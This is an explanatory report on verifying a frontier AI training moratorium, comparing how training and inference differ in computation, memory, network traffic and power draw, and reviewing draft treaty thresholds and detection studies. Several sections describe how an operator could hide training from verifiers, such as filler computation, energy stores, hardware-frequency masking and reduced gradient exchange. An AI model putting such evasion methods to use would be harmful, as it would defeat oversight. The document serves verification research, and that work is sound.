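# Telling permitted AI inference from prohibited training on monitored hardware

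## What a training moratorium would forbid, permit and have to check

A moratorium on frontier AI training would stop developers from creating new AI models at or beyond the present limit of capability, but would let them run the models they already have. Such a rule is hard to check because the same hardware can do both. An operator can switch chips from answering a chatbot's users to training its successor by loading different software, without changing the racks or the power supply. An inspector can count every chip in a data center, confirm that none has been removed, and still not know whether the chips are running a model or training one.

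No moratorium of this kind was in force at the end of September 2026. Six American AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that month, but it does not legally require them to change what they do, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Also in September, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing and for a United Nations institution that could enable verification. The call is not binding, and neither the United States nor China is among the signatories listed in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies have asked for the means to slow development together, though not for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In November, Martin and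 Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier development can be made verifiable and open to independent audit.

### Inference and training

The AI models at issue are very large mathematical functions. A model's behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Text enters the function as tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. In a forward pass, the chips run those numbers through the function, mostly by multiplying them by the weights, to produce an output. For a language model, the output is a probability for each token that could come next.

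Inference is the use of a finished model, and consists of forward passes. After each pass, the software picks a likely next token and adds it to the text, then runs another pass, until the answer is complete. Inference does not change the weights.

Training uses forward passes, as inference does, which makes the two harder for a verifier to tell apart. Training adds two operations, the backward pass and the optimizer update. In a toy model with a single weight, the output is *w* × *x*, with *w* = 2, and the training data pairs the input *x* = 3 with the correct output 9. The forward pass gives 6, so the squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which is the derivative of the error with respect to the weight. Here it is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so a slightly larger *w* would make the error smaller. The optimizer update then moves the weight a small step against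 the gradient. With a step size of 0.01, the weight moves from 2 to 2.18, and the next forward pass gives 6.54, slightly closer to 9.

A training run updates all of a model's weights together, using large batches of examples, thousands or millions of times. The usual optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, which the chips have to store from one step to the next. The training state consists of the weights, these averages and, if the developer uses them, high-precision copies of the weights. An operator who only serves users needs only the weights from this state. Most verification methods are designed to detect the traces that this difference leaves in computation, memory and network traffic.

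Developers usually distinguish pre-training, which builds a general model from a huge body of data, from post-training, which adapts that model. Post-training includes fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples and most reinforcement learning, which updates the model using its own scored attempts at a task.

### Where the line could run

The simplest rule would forbid any change to a model's weights. A verifier would not have to measure how much training took place, since a single update would be a violation. But the rule would also forbid a hospital from adapting a small model to its own scans and a student from training a model for homework.

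*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a more permissive line. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a long halt led by the United States and China. The draft defines a training run as broadly as the simple rule would need. The definition covers any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, by gradients or by other search and learning methods, and explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The draft's list of restricted development methods excludes prompting because it does not change the parameters. But the draft bans only training runs above a certain size, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform.

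The table gives the three limits and how long each of two clusters would take to reach them. The draft uses the H100, an Nvidia data-center chip, as its unit of computing capacity. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years for 16 H100s, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and half of the chips' theoretical speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The other times are scaled from theirs.

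| Limit in the draft | Operations | Effect | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Report and approval before the run | 7.3 days | about 2 minutes |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Ban on larger post-training runs | 73 days | 17 minutes |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all larger runs | 2 years | 2.8 hours |

The last column overstates what an operator could do, because no job spreads over 100,000 chips without loss. Even so, a violation would need only a small share of a data center that size, since 1,000 chips, or one percent, would reach the Strict Threshold in about twelve days.

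The draft sets its limits low on purpose. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing went into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use operations as a proxy and describe their numbers as best guesses. They cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model two years from now as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. For that reason the draft also restricts research on training methods and lets its technical body revise the thresholds.

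Post-training has a separate, stricter limit because of the models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them had openly released weights. A treaty cannot recall those weights, but it can try to prevent large modifications to them, so any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, however the developer describes it.

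Under this draft, a declared facility may lawfully do some training, so a verifier who establishes that chips are training must also determine how much training they are doing. Runs below the Monitored Threshold need no approval. For a run between the Monitored and the Strict Threshold, the operator must hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the number of operations, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing.

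A third way to draw the line is to list the models that may run. The draft's existing whitelist covers training techniques, and runs above the Monitored Threshold may use only those. A list of models would record the exact weights of each permitted system, and any other weights on the chips would be a breach. This comes close to banning every update, since an updated model no longer matches its entry and each legitimate adaptation would need a new one. However, the verifier would check what the chips have loaded and would not have to reconstruct what they computed earlier.

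### Why let the chips run at all

Switching off every chip would be far easier to verify, because a chip that draws no power is not training. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that AI systems may be producing a great deal of economic value or supporting critical services by the time a state wants to stop training, and they reserve shutdown for emergencies and transitions. The 2025 draft adds the diplomatic reason that letting member countries keep using their chips under supervision gives countries a reason to join.

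Leaving the chips intact shortens the warning time, because a state that abandons the agreement can start training at once, whereas rebuilding a destroyed chip industry might take it a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think supervision can work. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the burden falls on the operator, who must keep the hardware off until they can.

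Their bargain also assumes that running today's models is fairly harmless. As of August 2025, they wrote, existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough for inference alone to bring superintelligence much closer. If inference could do that, the verifier would have to examine what the models were working on, which they consider much harder than detecting the creation of a new model. A year later, that assumption looks weaker. According to the employees' statement covered by The Decoder, the leading companies believe they are on the verge of automating AI research. An automated researcher does its work by inference, so even a perfect test for training would not solve this problem.

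### Two questions about a declared cluster

The technical study of such checks largely begins with Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model. The paper describes two parties, using terms from computer security. The prover operates the chips and has to show that it follows the rule. The verifier, which may be a regulator, another state or an international inspectorate, checks the prover's claims.

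In Shavit's design, firmware on each chip would occasionally save a trace of the weights in its memory, and the prover would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and test whether the transcripts account for the saved weights. Supply-chain monitoring would keep chips from reaching secret facilities. The prover would show that a forbidden run did not happen partly by showing what the chips were doing instead, an idea that much of the later work keeps.

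Shavit wanted to separate permitted training from forbidden training, and he noted that the two can use identical hardware and differ only in code and data. A moratorium requires telling training from inference, which should be easier because they are different computations, but it may have to be done faster. Shavit's inspections would look back over the past few months, and he acknowledged that once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware.

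This kind of verification starts with declared clusters, which are groups of AI chips whose existence and permitted use the prover has reported. The 2025 draft would require a declaration for any group with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and would give states 120 days to bring all such groups into declared facilities.

Suppose an operator declares that a cluster of 10,000 chips spent March serving one named model to the public. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways this declaration could be wrong. It could be false, meaning the chips did not run the declared job, or it could be true but incomplete, meaning the cluster also did something the operator left out. Rerunning a sample of the declared work and comparing the outputs is a natural test for a false declaration. It does little to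 detect an incomplete one, because an operator who serves the public with 9,000 chips and trains on the other 1,000 can produce flawless records for everything it declared. To catch that operator, the verifier has to estimate how much the whole cluster could have computed and compare that with the declared total.

Baker and colleagues have two further goals: to confirm that accurately declared work satisfies the rules, and to find clusters that nobody declared. A prover needs only one gap in these checks to cheat. If a verifier would detect a false description 99 times in 100 but undeclared work only 30 times in 100 (the figures are invented), a prover intent on cheating will choose undeclared work, and the whole system will catch it only about 30 percent of the time. Small violations of several kinds can also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds for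 each check.

A complete declaration would contain model weights, code and users' data, which are among the most valuable secrets a company or government holds, so the verifier cannot simply inspect all of it. Baker and colleagues therefore want the checks to run inside equipment that both sides trust and that reveals little more than whether the checks passed.

They set out to verify computing on the scale of thousands of AI chips over several months, which does not quite fit the draft treaty. At the speed assumed in the table, even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the Strict Threshold. A method could therefore meet their standard and still miss the violation that Scher and colleagues worry about. They themselves say that sampling and approximation may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise, and they expect the chip-based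 and sensor-based methods to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

### A customer and a state

How much a prover can tamper with depends heavily on who it is. A company that rents chips from a cloud provider controls little beyond the software it loads. The provider owns the machines, cables and power meters, so the customer cannot rewire the building or replace a meter. The customer may still disguise one job as another, and the provider may have promised not to look at the customer's code. The provider is also backed by a government that can demand records and prosecute.

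A state that runs its own data centers, or shields a company that does, has all of those powers itself. It can open the chips, alter their firmware and tamper with any sensor that the verifier has not secured. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent of this kind, with physical access to the chips and potentially billions of dollars to spend on evasion. Shavit models the prover as a "covert adversary", which cheats only if it can still appear compliant. If a state expels the inspectors and trains openly, the verifier no longer has to detect the violation, and the response would be sanctions or worse.

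The two cases can overlap, since a customer may deceive a provider in a country that intends to comply. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to assign blame. A provider or host government should normally notice a violation before a foreign inspector does. Suspicion then falls on the customer, and also on the provider or government if it failed to report the violation.

Evidence that would convince a cloud provider may therefore do little to convince a rival state. Scher and Thiergart warn against inferring what a state could do from what companies do now to save money. Slowing a training run by 20 percent to disguise it as inference would be a poor commercial decision, but a government could easily afford it. They want verification to raise the cost of cheating by several orders of magnitude, for instance by making a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long. They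 had frontier-sized runs in mind, however. If the limit were as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, the 100,000-chip center in the table would reach it in about twelve days even if slowed a hundredfold.

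## How training and inference differ in computation, memory and network traffic

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a convenient example for comparing training and inference because DeepSeek has published unusually detailed accounts of how it trains and serves its models. Newer models have overtaken R1, but similar arithmetic applies to them. DeepSeek made R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3-Base (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). R1 is the same size as V3, 671 billion parameters (*LLMs4All*, 2025), so V3's hardware figures can stand in for R1's.

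R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a fraction of its parameters to process each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts and route each token to eight of them. Each of these layers also has one additional expert that processes every token. About 37 billion parameters are active per token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

### Operations per token

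In a forward pass, the chip multiplies each active weight by one number and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, or 74 billion for each token that R1 reads or writes.

The backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass because each layer needs two gradients. One is with respect to the layer's weights, and the other is with respect to its inputs, which carries the error back to the previous layer. In the one-weight model above, where *w* = 2 and the output was 3 too low, the weight gradient was −18, and the input gradient would be 2 × (−3) × 2 = −12. In a full-sized model, each gradient takes a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass. Training therefore needs 2 + 4 = 6 operations per active weight, or 222 billion per token for R1.

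*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, somewhat more than the rule of six predicts. Most of the gap is probably due to the rule leaving out the computation in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. The rule comes closer for a Meta Llama model whose 405 billion parameters are all active. It predicts 2,430 billion operations per token, and the paper gives 2,448 billion.

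The optimizer update adds very little time because it runs only once per step, after the chips have processed a whole batch. A full batch for V3 held 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens each, or about 63 million tokens in total. Each step took 19.9 seconds on 2,048 chips, including 0.3 seconds for the update.

A verifier can use the three-to-one ratio only if it knows how many tokens the chips processed. V3 was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens at 222 billion operations each, for a total of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to Scher and colleagues' figure for the model. R1 could process about 44 trillion tokens for users with the same number of operations. An operation count therefore gives an upper limit on how much training a cluster could have done, but does not show whether it did any.

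### What the chips hold in memory

Serving R1 requires one copy of its weights, which takes up about 0.7 terabytes (TB) at 8 bits (one byte) per weight. Training needs more than ten times as much memory. A common recipe uses 16 bytes per parameter for the training state and gradients together. DeepSeek's recipe for V3 used less, at 13 bytes per parameter if the working weights take one byte each.

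| Held in memory during training | Common recipe (bytes per parameter) | DeepSeek-V3 (bytes per parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights for the forward and backward passes | 2 | 1 |
| Gradients | 2 | 4 |
| High-precision copy of the weights | 4 | 4 |
| Running average of the gradients | 4 | 2 |
| Running average of the squared gradients | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 13 |
| Total for 671 billion parameters | 10.7 TB | 8.7 TB |

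The high-precision copy is needed because a single step changes most weights very slightly. In the 16-bit format that DeepSeek uses for its averages, the next number after 1 is about 1.008. Adding 0.0002 to a weight of 1 in that format would leave it at 1, so thousands of such steps would be lost to rounding. The optimizer uses the first running average to smooth out the noise between batches, and the second to set each weight's step size according to how strongly its gradients usually vary.

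During a training step, the chips also have to keep many intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. Inference can discard most of these results. It runs in two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in parallel, and in decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. The one large exception is the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that the model doesn't have to process the entire text again for each new one. Zhao and colleagues report that the cache takes about 70 kilobytes (KB) per token for V3 and R1.

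The KV cache grows large on a busy service, and at about 9.5 million tokens of live conversation it would occupy as much memory as R1's weights. DeepSeek's smallest unit for decode has 320 chips with 80 gigabytes (GB) each, a total of 25.6 TB, which would hold the whole training state twice over. Full memory is therefore normal in both kinds of work, and a verifier learns more from how the contents change than from how full the memory is. During inference, the KV cache changes constantly while the weights stay the same. During V3's training, the optimizer rewrote the weights and both averages about every 20 seconds.

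### What the chips send one another

DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chip, a version of the H100 with slower links. R1's weights would not fit on eight H800s, so both training and inference have to divide the model among chips. Engineers combine four ways of doing this.

| Method | Division of work | What the chips exchange | Use in training V3 | Use in serving V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Each chip holds a slice of the same weight matrices | Partial results, within every layer | None | Groups of 4 chips, for part of each layer |
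| Pipeline parallelism | Each chip holds different layers | Intermediate results, plus gradients in training | 16 stages | None described |
| Expert parallelism | Each chip holds different experts | Tokens on their way to and from their experts | 64 chips | 32 chips for prefill, 320 for decode |
| Data parallelism | Each chip or group holds a copy of the same weights and handles different inputs | Gradients in training, nothing in inference | Yes | Yes |

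The first three methods produce heavy traffic in both training and inference, so a sensor on the cables inside a group of chips using them would record large volumes of data during either. Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links. DeepSeek avoided it in training because its chips' links were too slow to make it efficient, but uses it in serving, where it shortens the wait for an answer. In prefill, DeepSeek's chips also pass tokens between experts by the same method as in training.

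With data parallelism, two copies of R1 that train on different examples have to combine their gradients before each update, or they would become two different models. Copies that serve different users do not need to communicate.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated how much traffic this adds for R1. At two bytes per gradient, each copy of the model sends 1.34 TB per step and receives as much. If a step lasts ten seconds, which they consider a reasonable order of magnitude, traffic in both directions averages more than 260 GB per second in total. For inference, they assume a group of 72 chips, each processing 10,000 tokens per second. At two bytes per token, the text comes to about 1.4 megabytes (MB) per second, so training needs nearly 200,000 times as much traffic. With the 19.9-second steps of V3's actual run, the factor would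 still be above 90,000. Scher and Thiergart rely on this gap when they suggest fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow links out of it. However, some training methods exchange gradients far less often.

The estimate for inference holds only if text is all that crosses the group's boundary. DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, so the KV cache must be sent between them, at 70 KB per token instead of the two bytes needed for text. If the 72 chips ran only prefill, at the same 10,000 tokens per second each, they would send out about 50 GB per second. A copy of R1 in training would send 67 GB of gradients per second at DeepSeek's step length, so the factor of 90,000 between training and inference would almost disappear. To preserve it, the operator would have to run both phases inside one group, which rules out at least one efficient way of serving a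 large model.

### Rhythm and power draw

In pre-training, all the chips follow the same cycle. Each takes its share of the batch through the forward and backward passes, the copies of the model combine their gradients, and the optimizer updates the weights. No chip can start the next step until all the others have finished the current one, as *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains. V3's pre-training repeated this cycle more than 200,000 times in just under two months.

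A chip uses much less power when it waits for data than when it computes, and since the chips wait together, the whole building's demand can rise and fall with them. An H100's power draw falls by 80 percent almost instantly when it switches from computing to communicating, according to *EasyRider* (2026), so a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts (MW). Stragglers and gaps in the pipeline add faster oscillations even when a job looks steady, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026). The swings can also be visible on the grid, well outside the data center. The American utility Dominion collected a year of grid measurements that contained a cycle of about 0.40 hertz, or one swing every 2.5 seconds, which observers at first mistook for a stability problem. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) cites this cycle as an example of the periodic swings that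 training can cause.

Inference also has a repeating pattern, but it occurs within each request, which goes through prefill and then decode. In prefill, the chips process many tokens at once and can use each weight they fetch from memory many times, so arithmetic speed limits them, much as it does in training. In decode, each user normally gets one new token per pass. The chips then fetch large amounts of data for relatively little arithmetic and spend much of their time waiting for memory. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes their power draw in this phase as lower and flat. The decode cycle is also far shorter than a training step. Zhao and colleagues calculate a theoretical minimum of 14.76 milliseconds per token for V3 on links like DeepSeek's.

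The best-known comparison of power use in training and inference comes from Microsoft's fleet, in measurements that Patel and colleagues made while designing POLCA, a system for managing power in inference clusters, and published in 2023. A training cluster's draw could change by up to 37.5 percent of its available power within two seconds, compared with 9 percent for an inference cluster. In a 50 MW cluster, those swings would be about 19 MW and 4.5 MW. Individual inference requests caused sharp peaks during prefill, sometimes above a chip's rated power, but they arrived at different times, so the peaks did not line up across the cluster. Over a whole day, inference power rose and fell with users' waking hours, whereas developers try to keep pre-training running day and night.

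These measurements predate today's chips, and more recent work shows how much both patterns depend on engineers' choices. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) reports that splitting a long prefill into chunks changes the share of time chips spend at peak power but hardly changes the peak itself. DeepSeek's training software has chips compute on one part of the batch while they send and receive data for another. Forward and backward passes overlap in this way for about 14 of the 19.9 seconds in each training step. DeepSeek did this for speed, but it should also reduce the swings between full power and near idleness.

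The level of power that training draws can vary, as can its rhythm. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. They plan the electricity supply around pre-training, which they treat as the job that draws the most power. They found that the cluster would do the most work with each chip limited to 80 percent of its maximum power, because the same supply could then feed more chips. A chip may therefore stay well below its rated power during training because its operator has limited electricity.

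R1's reinforcement learning departed further from the regular cycle of pre-training and included a large share of ordinary inference. The cluster generated 8,192 answers in a batch, scored them, then used them for 16 updates before generating more. Between these phases, the software moved models out of the chips' memory to make room for the next phase.

### Which differences an operator could remove

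Training necessarily changes the weights. Gradient-based training also needs a backward pass and the intermediate results that pass uses. A developer could avoid both by changing the weights at random and keeping the changes that improve the output, which takes only forward passes. This would be very inefficient for a model the size of R1, but it would still count as training under the draft treaty.

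Developers can avoid only some of the extra memory that training uses. The one-weight model learned without any running averages, and V3 needed three fewer bytes per parameter than the common recipe. A developer who accepted slower or less stable training could probably save more, but the gradients and intermediate results would still take up space.

Network traffic is more flexible. Copies that train one model together have to share what they have learned, but they can share less often than every step and use fewer than two bytes per gradient. The factor of 90,000 therefore reflects how developers train when nobody restricts their network. A verifier who relies on it needs to know how far a determined prover could reduce the traffic, and how much that would slow training.

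The power pulse is the easiest difference to remove, and operators have legitimate reasons to remove it. Southern Company, another American utility, limits the power swings a data center may impose on the grid to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz, and to 2.5 MW at higher frequencies. *EasyRider* presents a power supply for server racks that turns the sudden 80 percent drop into a gradual change over tens of seconds. A company that installed such equipment to get its grid connection approved would also hide the pulse from any meter outside the racks. The daily rhythm of inference is just as easy to remove, because an operator can fill the quiet hours with non-urgent work.

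Some of these signs are also easier for a verifier to observe than others. A meter on the power line can record the pulse, and a counter on a network cable can record the traffic, without access to the prover's secrets. The weights are harder to observe because they are among those secrets and are stored in the chips' memory.

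## Batched inference and other permitted jobs that resemble training

Data centers run non-urgent jobs when demand is low, and these are among the permitted jobs that most resemble training. They include summarizing archives of documents, testing new models on thousands of questions, and computing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that search engines compare to find texts with similar meanings. Nobody is waiting for any single answer, so the operator can queue the inputs and process them in large batches day and night. Some batches generate text that will later train another model, but generating that text is still ordinary inference.

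### Large offline batches

A large batch, like prefill, keeps a chip busy because each weight fetched from memory serves many tokens. Engineers call the number of operations per byte fetched the arithmetic intensity. If each weight is one byte, a chip performs two operations per byte when it decodes a single user's answer and 8,000 when it reads a 4,000-token prompt. Reading 400 ten-token messages together would have the same effect as reading the long prompt.

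The forward pass in training works the same way, so power stays high in both cases as long as the queue is full. Many batch jobs also do little or no decoding, which is the low-power phase of inference. An embedding model generates no text, and a multiple-choice test may need only one token per question.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) compared the arithmetic intensity of 286 non-training configurations with that of training on an H100. Of these, 101 (35 percent) fell within training's range. Reading prompts in 32-bit arithmetic matched training almost exactly, while decode remained limited by memory. They chose borderline cases on purpose, so the 35 percent does not estimate how much real inference looks like training. The overlap still rules out a test based on arithmetic intensity alone, and they instead rely on how a chip's readings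 change over time.

Batch inference jobs may also have a repeating power cycle like that of training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that follows a repeating cycle in a data center's power draw even when its frequency drifts. An ordinary chat service has no fixed cycle, because the software adds and removes users' requests at every decoding step. But a bulk evaluation, or a group of machines that only processes prompts, repeats synchronized forward passes and data transfers. Kimpson and colleagues expect that such work could trigger their detector, but they have not measured this. They tested the detector on simulated power data in which inference meant ordinary serving, with prompts arriving at random, so its low false-alarm rate there is little evidence of how often batch jobs would trigger it.

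The hardware can add its own periodic signal. On a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, Kimpson and colleagues found a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 hertz that came from the card's power management and appeared whenever the load varied. They suggest that a verifier keep a list of such frequencies for each facility, as physicists do when they search for gravitational waves. However, an operator who knew the list could hide training by running it at one of the listed frequencies.

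Batch inference still has no backward pass, optimizer update or gradient exchange. The update is the easiest of these to see from a chip's electricity supply. During the update, the chip moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic, so its power draw dips briefly. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 language models in training and in forward passes over prompts, with the same batch size for both, and also recorded 25 non-AI jobs. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy. At data-center scale, the power dip from the update can be rare. In V3's training run, it would have come only about every 20 seconds.

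Even when the current differs between training and inference, a classifier may not recognize the difference in a new job. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to prefill by a small model of 168 million parameters, also on an H200. The version built from ordinary recordings labeled 2.4 percent of the prefill as training. The version that had also learned from examples of disguised training caught hidden training that the first version missed, but it wrongly labeled all of the prefill as training.

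Kimpson proposes comparing a chip's current with recordings of the work its operator has declared. The method flagged all prefill when the recordings left it out. With prefill included, it flagged one five-second window in 170, although Kimpson had to test it on the same recordings that defined normal work. An operator who runs large batches would therefore have to declare them separately from chat and let the verifier record them.

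Network traffic distinguishes most batch jobs from training more clearly, because the documents and results sent over the network are small. In its design *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, Lucid Computing, which develops verification systems, estimates that a group of 72 chips would output 1 to 2 MB per second for text and about 10 MB per second for embeddings, and would receive 30 to 60 MB per second when the prompts contain many images. An AI research tool produced these estimates and nobody has tested them, but even the highest is about a thousandth of the 67 GB of gradients per second that a copy of R1 would send in training.

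### Serving systems with heavy internal traffic

The network signal weakens when the KV cache travels between separate prefill and decode machines, as in the estimate for R1. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University benchmarked several models for *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026). They divided the size of each prompt's cache by the time a machine with eight H200s took to compute it, which gives the rate at which the machine must send data to avoid falling behind.

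| Model | 1,000-token prompts | 32,000-token prompts | 128,000-token prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.6 GB/s | 7.5 GB/s | 6.0 GB/s |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5 GB/s | 4.2 GB/s | 2.7 GB/s |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.5 GB/s | 1.0 GB/s | 0.9 GB/s |
| Ring-2.5-1T | 0.9 GB/s | 0.3 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s |

The two lower models send less on long prompts because most of their layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of an entry for every earlier token. But all these rates are far above the 10 KB per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured for inference on their two-machine cluster. Training on the same cluster produced 2 to 3 GB per second, less than MiniMax-M2.5 needs for long prompts. H200s would probably have sent more in training than their four A100s, which are slower, but a single limit on bytes per second still could not separate inference from training.

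AI agents add to this traffic because they take many turns in one long session. According to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), DeepSeek and Mooncake (Moonshot's serving system) both send the full cache to a decode machine at every turn. At R1's 70 KB per token, a 100,000-token session would send 7 GB per turn, even if the user added only a few words. The timing of the traffic also varies, since Mooncake sends the cache layer by layer during prefill, while other software sends it all in a burst afterwards.

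Operators have little commercial reason to reduce these transfers. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) calculates that existing data-center networks can carry them without slowing the service. The transfers may also spread beyond single data centers, since *Prefill-as-a-Service* proposes sending caches between them. In its case study, which models performance from measured data, 32 H200s send an average of 1.6 GB per second to another cluster over ordinary Ethernet. If operators adopt this design, a verifier looking for training spread over several sites would find heavy traffic between sites that only serve users.

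The direction and volume of network traffic can still distinguish split serving from training. In split serving, the cache moves from prefill machines to decode machines, and its size should match the number of tokens in the prompts. In training, each copy of the model sends and receives similar amounts. Keeping both phases of serving inside one group of chips would preserve this network signal and need not reduce performance. *Beyond the Buzz* finds that split serving performs better in larger groups with fast links.

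DeepSeek's decode unit spreads a model's experts over 320 chips, so a limit on traffic between small groups of chips would disrupt it. If the verifier draws the boundary around the whole unit, the chips inside have enough memory to train V3 without sending gradients across the boundary. At the per-chip speed of V3's own training run, they would reach the draft treaty's Strict Threshold in about three and a half months.

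Loading a model is a simpler case. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB per second between machines, and loading exceeded it even in their small test. At that speed, R1's weights would take about eight days to arrive. Loading also replaces the weights in memory, which could set off a check for updates. But the transfer is brief and goes in one direction, and the verifier can compare the new weights with an approved file. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts or passing the weights through a server that the verifier trusts.

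### Images, simulations and filler

Most image and video generators start from random noise and refine the whole picture over many forward passes, so they do a lot of arithmetic for each file they deliver. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, image generation peaked at about 700 KB per second between machines, close to their proposed limit but thousands of times below training's rate. Video generation sent less because the chips computed for longer between deliveries. Image recognition can also resemble training inside the chip. Some of Rahman and Tajdari's image-recognition models reached training's arithmetic intensity while processing only one image at a time.

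Scientific simulation may be harder to distinguish from training at scale. A weather model divides the atmosphere among many chips, which exchange values along the borders of their regions after each time step. Like training, this alternates computation with synchronized communication. Rahman and Tajdari tested Fourier transforms, simulations of moving bodies, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, but on no more than eight chips in one machine. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded mostly single operations, such as sorting or multiplying matrices, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin left out non-AI work. None of them tested a simulation that runs across many machines.

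Kimpson's comparison with declared work showed an alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI jobs. This is correct if the test is meant to check the declaration, but not if it is meant to detect training. A laboratory that switches its chips to climate research would have to tell the verifier beforehand.

Operators who must limit their power swings can use an energy store that discharges while the chips compute and recharges while they communicate. Kimpson and colleagues, who did not test this, point out that it would not slow training, although the operator would pay for the equipment, its wear and the energy lost in each cycle. A meter between the store and the chips would still record the swings.

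Moving the meter does not help if the operator smooths power demand with filler, arithmetic that a waiting chip performs only to keep its power draw up. Filler can cover the gaps in a training step or make a lightly used inference cluster look as busy as a training cluster. Because nobody needs its output, a verifier would struggle to check a claim that a fifth of the cluster's operations were filler. An agreement could require a fixed filler program whose results the verifier can reproduce. Such a program would need no model weights and hardly any network traffic, so large network transfers or a training state in memory would contradict the operator's claim.

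### Gradients without weight changes

Interpretability researchers often use gradients to study how a model's internal computation produces its answers. In the one-weight model above, the gradient with respect to the input was −12, so a slightly larger input would reduce the error. A researcher can make the same calculation for every word of a prompt to estimate which words mattered most, without changing any weight. Safety researchers also use gradients to search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

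This work needs less computation and memory than training. Researchers who want only the gradients with respect to the inputs can skip those with respect to the weights, which reduces the computation from six operations per active weight to four. They also need only one of the 13 bytes per parameter in DeepSeek's training recipe, the byte for the working weight, plus room for intermediate results. Some methods do need the weight gradients, such as those that estimate which training examples most influenced an answer.

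A rule against computing gradients would forbid all of this research, but it would permit training by random changes to the weights. A rule against changing weights, which is closer to the draft treaty's definition of training, would permit this research but forbid that kind of training. Interpretability researchers also train small models to interpret the internal activity of larger ones. A ban on every weight update would forbid this, though such runs could stay below the draft's Monitored Threshold. If a moratorium is meant to leave time for safety research, a ban on computing gradients would stop some of that research.

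Power readings may not distinguish real training from runs that discard their updates. Kimpson recorded ordinary training runs with every update discarded, and the comparison with declared work flagged them just as it flagged real training. Kimpson likens such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not establish a violation. Interpretability work that never runs an optimizer might be easier to tell from training, because it would lack the power dip that Gargiulo and Kulp found highly recognizable.

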